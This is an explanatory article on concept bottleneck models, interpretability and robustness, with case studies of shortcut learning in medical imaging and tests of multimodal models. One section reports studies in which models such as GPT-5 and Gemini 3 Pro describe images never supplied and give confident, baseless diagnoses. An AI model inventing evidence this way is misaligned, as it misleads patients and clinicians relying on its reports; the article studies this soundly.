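# Interpretability and robustness of black-box machine learning, and whether concept-based models deliver them

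## How concept-based models work and what they are meant to fix

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. For images and text, the most accurate models are usually neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Even with access to all of these numbers, a person cannot explain why a given input led to a given output in terms a doctor or a judge would use. Concept-based models are one proposed remedy. They base their predictions on concepts, which are attributes of the input that people can name and check, such as "bone spur" on an x-ray or "striped chest" on a bird. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) put into its present form. A CBM first predicts the concepts, then uses only those predictions to predict the answer.

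Their leading example is the knee. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe). They look for narrowing of the gap between the bones, bone spurs, and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone under the cartilage. The *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* describes grade 2 as clear spurs with possible narrowing, grade 3 as definite narrowing with some sclerosis, and grade 4 as pronounced narrowing with severe sclerosis. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knee-xRAI* that a disagreement of one grade can move a patient from conservative treatment to injections into the joint.

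An end-to-end model, which maps input to label with no concept layer, might grade a knee x-ray as 3. A radiologist who would have graded it 2 can do little more than overrule the model or defer to it. She cannot find out whether it treated a shadow on the film as a bone spur. Given the same x-ray, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) returns a list of scores (narrowing moderate, spur present, sclerosis absent) and the grade computed from them. If the spur is really a flaw in the image, she can correct that score and see the new grade.

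### Black boxes, interpretability and robustness

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Concept-based models address the complexity, which remains even when the code is published. A black-box model in this sense is one that people cannot follow from input to output, even if they can read its parameters.

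Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly say why a model gave an output and what would change it. A plausible but false explanation doesn't count. Rudin doubts that any all-purpose definition is possible, because what helps a user differs from one field to the next. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless proposes a general definition, under which a function is interpretable to a user if the user, starting from the same inputs translated into familiar terms, arrives at the same results. By this definition, interpretability depends on the person, so a radiologist may be able to follow a model that a patient cannot. It is also a matter of degree, because a user may match the model's results on some inputs but not others.

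Under the same definition, being certain that a user and a model always agree requires comparing them on every possible input. Concepts reduce the number of comparisons. An image of only 100 black-or-white pixels has 2^100 (about 10^30) possible versions, while ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Comparing on concepts is enough only if they keep everything in the image that bears on the answer, which is called concept completeness, and if the model's "bone spur" output tracks bone spurs. Much of the later dispute about CBMs concerns these two conditions.

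Another approach leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate method to explain the finished model, which is called post-hoc explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with networks that produce an explanation along with the prediction. Concept-based models belong to this second group, as do networks that compare an input with stored typical cases and networks that contain explicit logical rules.

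Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its inputs change. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly describes a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a review, found the notion ill-defined across machine learning and divided it into robustness to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make a model fail, and robustness to natural changes, such as a new scanner or a different population of patients. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Shifts do the most damage when the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere.

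Interpretability and robustness are separate properties, and NIST lists them under different headings. A rule like "severe if the joint gap is under 40 pixels" is very easy to interpret, but it fails when a clinic buys a scanner with a different resolution. A network that nobody can follow may keep working with the new scanner if its training images came from many scanners. A CBM could therefore have one property without the other. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works on CBMs, identifies possible robustness failures in every part of the design, from the processing of the raw image to the step from concepts to label.

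### The two parts of a concept bottleneck model

Write x for the input, c for the list of k true concept values, and y for the true label. A CBM consists of a concept encoder g, which turns x into k predicted concept scores ĉ = g(x), and a label predictor f, which turns those scores into a predicted label. The whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

In Koh and colleagues' knee model, x is an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, g compresses it into ten numbers, and f turns those into a grade. Task accuracy is how often (or how nearly) the final label is right, and concept accuracy is the same for the predicted concepts. A designer can turn almost any neural network into a CBM by resizing one layer to k units and adding a penalty during training whenever a unit differs from its assigned concept. Training therefore needs examples with concept labels as well as final labels, but the trained model can be used without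 concept labels because it predicts the concepts itself.

This is a bottleneck because f receives only ĉ. Many networks predict concepts alongside the label, so changing a concept score doesn't change the label. Others pass f both the concepts and the image. Knee-xRAI, a recent example, measures narrowing, spurs and sclerosis and condenses them into 50 numbers, but the version meant for clinics also feeds an encoding of the whole x-ray into the final step. That version agrees with the reference grades far better than the one restricted to the measurements (0.84 against 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although the two also use different kinds of classifier. However, a radiologist who corrects the spur measurement can no longer be sure that the grade reflects the correction, because evidence of the same spur may still affect the grade through the image.

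Even in a strict CBM, people can inspect only the second half of the model, which predicts the label from the concepts. The encoder g is normally an opaque deep network, so people can see that a bone spur scored highly but not why. The label predictor also has to be simple for people to follow it. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, in which every concept has one weight per species. For knees, they used a small three-layer network, which is harder to interpret.

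In 2009, before concept-based models had that name, researchers were already recognising faces and animal species from named attributes. End-to-end networks then became more accurate than those systems. Koh and colleagues revived the approach with modern networks and reported accuracy competitive with end-to-end models. Of the works Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

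### One correction, worked through

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually a corrected one, and recomputes the label. In an example with invented numbers, a CBM estimates the probability that a knee has severe osteoarthritis from three concept scores between 0 and 1. Its label predictor, a logistic regression, multiplies each score by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

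| | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 0.7 | 3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Bone spur | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Sclerosis | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Constant | | | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Total z | | | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Probability of severe disease | | | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The model initially gives a probability of 75 percent, and narrowing and the spur account for nearly all of the total. The radiologist examines the film, decides that the spur is an artefact, and changes its score from 0.9 to 0. This lowers the total by 1.8 and the probability to 33 percent. The change requires no retraining, and she could have worked out the result on paper beforehand.

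The correction does not change the other scores, so if the same artefact had also raised the sclerosis score, that error would still be in the total. The intervention also shows only how the model's prediction changes, not what would happen to the knee. Koh and colleagues use the example of swelling, which may predict arthritis well without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the prediction even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

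### Training the encoder and the predictor

Training adjusts g and f to make a loss as small as possible over the training examples. The loss measures how far predictions are from the truth. A CBM has two losses, one for concepts and one for labels, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of balancing them.

| Scheme | Concept encoder g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | LabelLoss(f(c), y) |
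| Sequential | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | LabelLoss(f(g(x)), y), with g held fixed |
| Joint | LabelLoss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

Under independent training, f learns from true concept values, but in use it receives predicted ones, which contain errors. This mismatch lowers accuracy when nobody intervenes, but training on true values helps when someone corrects a concept, because f then receives the kind of input it was trained on. Sequential training lets f adapt to the encoder's systematic errors. If g is poor at detecting sclerosis, for example, f can learn to give sclerosis little weight.

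Joint training goes further and lets the learned concepts shift in whatever way improves label prediction, to a degree set by λ (lambda), the weight on the concept loss. As λ approaches 0, the concept loss drops out and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with a layer of k units that need not mean anything. As λ grows very large, concept accuracy takes priority and the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for knees and λ = 0.01 for birds, choosing the value with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high. No value of λ is neutral, because each one sets how far the concepts may depart from their names to improve label prediction.

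All of these schemes require people to annotate the concepts. In many newer systems, called annotation-free CBMs, language or vision-language models name or score the concepts instead.

### Yes-or-no concepts and graded ones

The worked example used soft concepts, so f received a score of 0.9 for the spur. A model with hard concepts first rounds each score to 0 or 1. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes the two types by the label predictor's inputs, which must be binary in a hard CBM but can be probabilities in a soft CBM. With a cut-off of 0.5, the example's scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2 become 1, 1 and 0, the total becomes 2, and the probability of severe disease rises from 75 to 88 percent. It falls to exactly 50 percent after the radiologist marks the spur as absent.

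Rounding discards useful information about uncertainty, since a spur scored at 0.51 then counts for as much as one scored at 0.99. But keeping soft scores lets a jointly trained encoder use the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 to pass on something about the knee that has nothing to do with spurs. Information that a concept score carries beyond the value of the concept it is named after is called information leakage.

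Some models pass on logits, raw scores that can take any value and that a fixed formula converts into probabilities. Koh and colleagues did this in their sequential and joint bird models, but it makes concepts awkward to correct because no particular logit means "yes". They set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its logits across the training data for "yes" and to the 5th for "no", which is admittedly ad hoc. When they trained a joint model that passed on probabilities instead, interventions worked better but accuracy without interventions was worse.

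### Concept embedding models

A list of concepts is rarely complete, and a strict bottleneck loses whatever the list leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, responded by widening the channel. Their design represents each concept by a pair of vectors (lists of m numbers), c⁺ for the concept being present and c⁻ for its being absent. The network computes both from the image. A scoring function reads the pair and outputs a probability p that the concept is present, and the model then blends the two vectors in that proportion:

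ĉ = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻.

The label predictor receives all the concepts' blended vectors joined end to end, so its input has k times m numbers instead of k. The model is trained jointly on a weighted sum of label loss and concept loss, as before.

A person intervenes by overriding p. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the vectors have two entries and that for a given knee c⁺ is (2, 1), c⁻ is (0, −1), and the model puts the probability of a spur at 0.1. The blend is then (0.2, −0.8). If a radiologist sees a spur and sets p to 1, the label predictor receives (2, 1) instead. During training, p is randomly replaced by its true value with a fixed probability, so that the label predictor learns from corrected inputs and interventions have the intended effect.

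Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented concept embedding models as a way past the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) disagree, arguing in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that these models favour accuracy at the expense of interpretability. The architecture lends their argument some support. In an ordinary CBM, the label predictor receives the same number for every knee marked "spur: yes". In a concept embedding model, c⁺ is computed afresh from each x-ray, so the label predictor can receive quite different vectors for two knees with the same list of concepts, and the person who set p to 1 cannot read what other information those vectors contain. Users can still switch a concept between present and absent, however, and for some of them that may be enough.

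### The knee and bird datasets

Two datasets recur in experiments on CBMs, and the way researchers prepared them affects what the results can show.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) as a study at several medical centres of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 records from 4,172 patients, where a record is one knee at one visit. They split the data by patient, so no patient had records in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. Radiologists had graded 18 features besides overall severity. Koh and colleagues excluded eight of these, such as cysts, as too rare to learn because each was absent in at least 95 percent of the training data. The remaining ten features became the concepts: spurs and sclerosis at four sites each, and joint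 space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee.

Labels for narrowing were available for every participant, but the study's readers assessed the other features only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For the rest, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that no radiologist looked. Because the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, the two grades were merged, so the task has four levels instead of five.

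The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers who were not bird experts labeled the photographs for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they often disagreed, for instance over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labeled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, leaving the 112 concepts in the usual version.

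The vote removes noise, but it also gives every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels, so the labels depend only on the species. They stay the same whatever the bird's age or sex, and even when a branch hides the belly whose colour is labelled. An encoder can score well on "belly colour" by recognising the species first and inferring the colour from it, the reverse of the order the design is meant to enforce. The knee labels are better in this respect, because two knees of the same grade can differ in their concepts.

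### Two promises

The case for CBMs comes down to two promises, one for each of the worries about black-box models.

The first is that people can check the model and correct it. Knab and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a living room in which a model wrongly scores "bed" at 0.8. When a user sets the score to 0, the label changes to "living room". A developer can use the same scores to tell whether a wrong answer came from the encoder, which detected a bed where there was none, or from the label predictor, which chose the wrong label despite correct concept scores. Both uses require that the score measure the concept it is named after and that somebody notice when it is wrong.

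The second promise is that a CBM will rely less on irrelevant features of the input. Suppose every robin in a training set was photographed against the sky. An end-to-end model can then use the sky to identify robins, and it fails on robins in the grass. A concept such as wing colour is shared by many species, photographed against many backgrounds, so the sky is a poor predictor of it, and using the sky helps a model less if it must first predict wing colour. Koh and colleagues offer this reasoning but would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust, and they caution that much depends on which concepts and which changes in the data are involved. The encoder still receives the whole photograph, so if a concept regularly appears with something else, as "outdoors" does with grass, the encoder can learn to detect the grass instead. The model then still relies on a shortcut,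 but the score labelled "outdoors" hides it.

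## Documented failures of opaque models

In the mid-1990s, a research project on the cost of health care compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that they reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers rejected the networks anyway because of something they noticed in a different model.

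### The asthma rule

The other model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

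The researchers presumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule, since they had learned from the same kind of data, but nobody found it inside them. The researchers knew several ways to remove the rule and were more worried about similar patterns they could not detect. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that anyone could set to zero.

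Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each term and delete it. The asthma pattern reappeared, and the model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read.

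An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model scored higher by rating them as low-risk. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, presumably because an insurer wants to know what happens under usual care. The model needs repair only if someone uses it to choose the care. No hospital used the networks, so the number of patients they would have harmed is unknown.

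### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

People could look up asthma because it had its own column in the data, but an image has no such columns. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using chest x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on x-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new x-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on x-rays from Indiana.

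The network's AUC was also lower on each hospital separately (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH) than on the two combined, which suggests that it was partly relying on which hospital an x-ray came from. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's x-rays and only 1.2 percent of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gives an AUC of 0.861 without looking at the lungs.

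Zech and colleagues then trained a second network to identify the hospital from the x-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images from each hospital. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty. Another network separated images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards without an error. The researchers noticed only after going through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, one of which stored its images with black and white inverted.

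These results show that the images contained the information, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new patients from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
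|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on x-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. Its results in Indiana were worse in all four unequal sets than in the balanced one. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 x-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the model's results at the training hospitals and in Indiana is large in the most unequal sets and almost zero in the balanced one.

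### How training produces a shortcut

In the first row of the table, 990 of 10,000 Mount Sinai patients had pneumonia, compared with 10 of 10,000 NIH patients.

The network can lower its training loss by using signs of pneumonia in the lungs or signs of which hospital the image came from. The lung signs are often faint and differ from patient to patient. The hospital signs are sharp and appear in almost every image, and they help predict pneumonia because a Mount Sinai patient is 99 times as likely to have it. The loss counts only wrong predictions, regardless of whether the right ones have a medical basis. The network therefore learns to use both kinds of evidence, and it tends to learn the easier one first. This leaves less error to drive further learning, so the network gains less from getting better at reading lungs.

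Developers usually test a model on images set aside at random before training, so the test set contains the same shortcut. In this example, 99 percent of the test patients with pneumonia would come from Mount Sinai, but only 47 percent of those without it. Sorting by hospital alone then gives an AUC of about 0.76. In Indiana, where all the patients come from the same place, sorting by hospital gives 0.5. Collecting more test images from the original two hospitals would only measure the inflated score more precisely. A random split does catch a different fault, in which the network memorises individual training images.

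### COVID-19 models and the marks on the film

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest x-rays with high accuracy. They had usually taken their positive and negative images from different collections, so every difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model. Its 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative images from the NIH. When they tested it on x-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half its predictive performance.

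To find out why, the researchers used saliency maps, a post-hoc explanation that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. The maps often highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. To test the markers' influence, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative x-ray and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The positive image's marker multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million, and the reverse swap divided the positive patient's odds by almost 300. The exact factors mean little because this was a single pair of images, but the test showed that a mark unrelated to the lungs could decide the diagnosis.

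The model's performance dropped similarly when the researchers trained it on the Spanish data and tested it elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images in that data came from the same region. Testing at another hospital isn't a complete safeguard, because a shortcut that also works there will raise the score. The models relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. The work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, as the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported.

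### Why a tiny change can alter the output

The models above failed because their data changed by accident. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that people could also cause failures on purpose with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image too small for a human to notice. They found these perturbations by calculating which pixel changes would push a network towards a wrong label. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness arises largely because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the network's output.

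Take a linear model that computes a total z as in the knee example, but from pixels instead of concept scores. Suppose the image is 224 by 224 pixels in shades of grey, the size to which Zech and colleagues reduced their x-rays. It has 50,176 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, which is an invented figure. An attacker now makes each pixel lighter by 1/255, a single shade of grey, where its weight is positive, and darker by the same amount where its weight is negative. Each of these changes raises z by only 0.00004, but they all push in the same direction:

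change in z = (change per pixel) × (number of pixels) × (average size of a weight) = 1/255 × 50,176 × 0.01 ≈ 1.97.

If z was −1, the model's predicted probability of disease has risen from 27 percent to 72 percent, and nobody could detect the change by looking at the image.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of the changes raise z and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels and is about 0.009 here, 224 times smaller than the effect of the attack. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Small changes have much less effect when there are few inputs. Changing the three scores in the knee example by 1/255 each would move that total by just 0.02. But an attacker would target the pixels, and a CBM's encoder still receives all of them.

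Deep networks behave roughly linearly over such small distances, even though they are nonlinear overall. An attacker can also take several small steps and recalculate the best direction after each one.

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate perturbed images during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust network labels 93.6 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28 percent when a standard set of attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255. The best ordinary network labels 99.5 percent of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and far more categories, the 30 defended networks averaged 73 percent on unaltered images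 and 47 percent under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 4/255. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured accuracies from 38.8 to 53.6 percent for eleven defended networks under attacks with the same limit.

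Attackers without access to a commercial model's parameters can design a perturbation on another model and try it on the commercial one. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that one such attack succeeded about 69 percent of the time against two small GPT-4.1 models, but 33 and 47 percent of the time against two small GPT-5 models. Size alone doesn't seem to explain improvements like this. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier tests on openly available models in which neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution improved robustness.

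### Current systems that answer without the image

The x-ray networks of 2018 and 2020 each did one job, whereas large multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, accept text and images together and answer questions about almost anything, including x-rays. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six of these models on medical questions that came with pictures. On a set named after the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5 answered 80.9 percent of the questions correctly with the pictures and 67.6 percent without them. On a second set, named after the journal *JAMA*, its accuracy fell by less than four percentage points when the pictures were removed.

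When models correctly answer questions about medical images without seeing the image, much of the fault lies in the tests, since a written case history can give away the diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3 percent correctly with the image and 37.7 percent without it, compared with 20 percent expected from random guessing. When the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the image fell to exactly 20 percent. It had apparently been relying on associations between questions and familiar sets of options, possibly memorised from the internet.

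The models seemed more robust when the image was present. Shuffling the options raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3 to 70.9 percent, a difference of eight questions that may be chance. In a more demanding test of 40 questions, the researchers replaced each image with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They interpret the drop as reliance on memorised pairs of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder.

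In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images that they never supplied. On average, the models described the missing image over 60 percent of the time, without any sign of doubt. When the researchers added instructions common in evaluations, most models described missing images in 90 to 100 percent of cases. Gemini 3 Pro's diagnoses from imaginary images leaned towards illness, including heart attacks and melanoma, so a failed upload could lead to an urgent and baseless warning. *Hearsay* (2026) found that such invented diagnoses also vary with the patient's demographic details in the text. Some answers acknowledged in prose that the image was missing but still filled in the diagnosis field.

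Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest x-rays, with the x-rays removed. On held-out questions from the same collection, it beat every multimodal model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The wording of the questions served as a shortcut, as the metal token did in the hospital example. The model's written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those of a model that had the image, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image.

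### Current systems when the evidence changes

Real scans arrive in varying order and quality. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models on brain scans from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma (a cancer that starts in the brain) and half with a tumour that had spread to the brain from elsewhere. The models could choose either diagnosis or answer "unsure". The researchers then changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the slices or of the two diagnoses in the question. In a separate test, they removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist reviewed 30 of these reduced scans and judged none sufficient for a diagnosis.

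In each table cell, the first number is for scans with a contrast agent and the second is for T2 scans, which are sensitive to water in the tissue.

| Model | Answer changed when slices were reversed | Answer changed when diagnoses swapped places | Still gave a diagnosis without the tumour slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 26.7% / 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 58.9% / 22.2% |
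| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 31.1% / 1.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 76.1% / 27.8% |

MedGemma, the only one of the four with special medical training, was by far the least stable. The others were unstable partly because the task was difficult. On T2 scans, GPT-5.4 was right only 52 percent of the time before any changes, and a model that is close to guessing changes its answers easily. More relevant to interpretability, the models' reports of which slices contained the tumour stayed stable while their diagnoses flipped, so a user who checked only those reports would have had no warning.

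The effect of poor image quality depends heavily on the model and the type of damage. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of five models on clean medical images, at 67 percent, but lost 36 points on degraded ones. GPT-4o-mini started at 50 percent and lost fewer than 8 points, which left it ahead. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) degraded photographs of the retina until they were no longer usable. In the cases it had originally got right, MedGemma still answered 65 percent of the time when the damage was noise, but only 16 percent when it was blur.

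The newest systems in these studies also fail on cases that doctors select for being tricky. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics. Physicians passed 47 of the 224 answers, or 21 percent. Every case had to contain something that experts expected to mislead a model, so the result doesn't estimate how often the systems fail in a clinic. All seven systems failed the same eleven cases, and on nine of the eleven multiple-choice questions most of them chose the same wrong option. These shared errors make a second system less useful as a check on the first.

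Some of these weaknesses have shrunk. Gu and colleagues found that newer models did modestly better than older ones, even under stricter conditions. GPT-5.4 withheld a diagnosis more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the tumour slices were missing, and explicitly telling it to answer "unsure" when the evidence was insufficient reduced its unsupported diagnoses further, from 26.7 to 20 percent on contrast scans. Bunzel found that adversarial training reduces accuracy less than it used to.

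The clearest remaining weakness is that models answer without evidence, and in some cases this has got worse. GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent on the 175 questions without their images because it often refused to answer, while its successors guessed. Asadi and colleagues found that the newest versions of a model sometimes invented images more often than older ones. Adversarial perturbations also still work. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison mislabels about a quarter of the images under attack.

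### How far the cases generalise

A good case study proves a failure is possible and can identify its cause, as the swapped markers did. It is weak evidence of how common the failure is, because researchers tend to study models they already suspect. Even Zech and colleagues, who made no such selection, found a significant drop in performance at other hospitals in only three of their five comparisons. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* comes closer to a survey. It tested four collections of COVID-19 x-rays for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast, and found them in the one assembled by computer scientists but not in the three curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. However, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review from a year into the pandemic that found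 no clinically viable radiology models for COVID-19, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

The cases are also weak evidence that an interpretable model would have avoided the failure. Logistic regression learned the asthma pattern, as the rule-based model did. Being able to read the model helped because asthma was a named input and its readers knew enough medicine to be surprised. For x-rays, DeGrave and colleagues tried a simpler model, a logistic regression on features extracted by a neural network, and it lost just as much performance at other hospitals, although those features had no names that a doctor could have checked. They also found the faults in their opaque models by using saliency maps and editing the images, without an interpretable model.

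Neither x-ray study included a concept-based model. Training a CBM on a concept such as "cloudy patches in the lung" might have directed it towards signs of the disease. But its encoder might instead have learned to predict the concept from markers of the collection each x-ray came from, just as an encoder might predict "outdoors" from grass.

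## Arguments for and against requiring interpretable models

A hospital that knows about failures like these can insist on models that people can follow, attach a post-hoc explanation to each answer from a black box, or ignore the inner workings and test the outputs more thoroughly. The choice depends partly on what the explanation is for, because a developer, a radiologist and a rejected loan applicant need different things from it.

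### What people need explanations for

To find faults before anyone uses a model, developers need an account of how it treats all inputs, including rare ones that a test set may lack. The asthma pattern was easy to remove from the logistic regression because it was a single weight. But an explanation can help find faults without being fully reliable, if somebody tests the suspicions it raises. The COVID-19 researchers suspected from saliency maps that the left-right markers mattered, and confirmed it by swapping the markers. Even Rudin, who opposes post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions, thinks such an explanation would have exposed the pneumonia model's reliance on the type of x-ray equipment.

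An expert who wants to catch a model's wrong answer needs an explanation of that single case, in terms she can quickly check against the image. The explanation also has to look different when the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model grades 900 of 1,000 knee X-rays correctly, and a radiologist re-examines every X-ray whose explanation looks odd to her. If explanations look odd for 10 percent of the right answers and 70 percent of the wrong ones, she re-examines 160 X-rays and finds 70 of the 100 errors. If they look odd for 10 percent of both, she re-examines 100 X-rays and finds 10 errors, as many as she could expect to find by picking 100 at random.

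Experts also have to combine the model's output with facts it leaves out. COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested after release, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to consider that themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, and they could have learned it from a published formula.

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about her were used to make it. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and typing errors seem to be common. If each entry has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, 73 percent of defendants have at least one error in their file. A defendant can find these errors by reading the entries, even if the formula is secret. She needs to know much more to argue that the formula itself is unfair.

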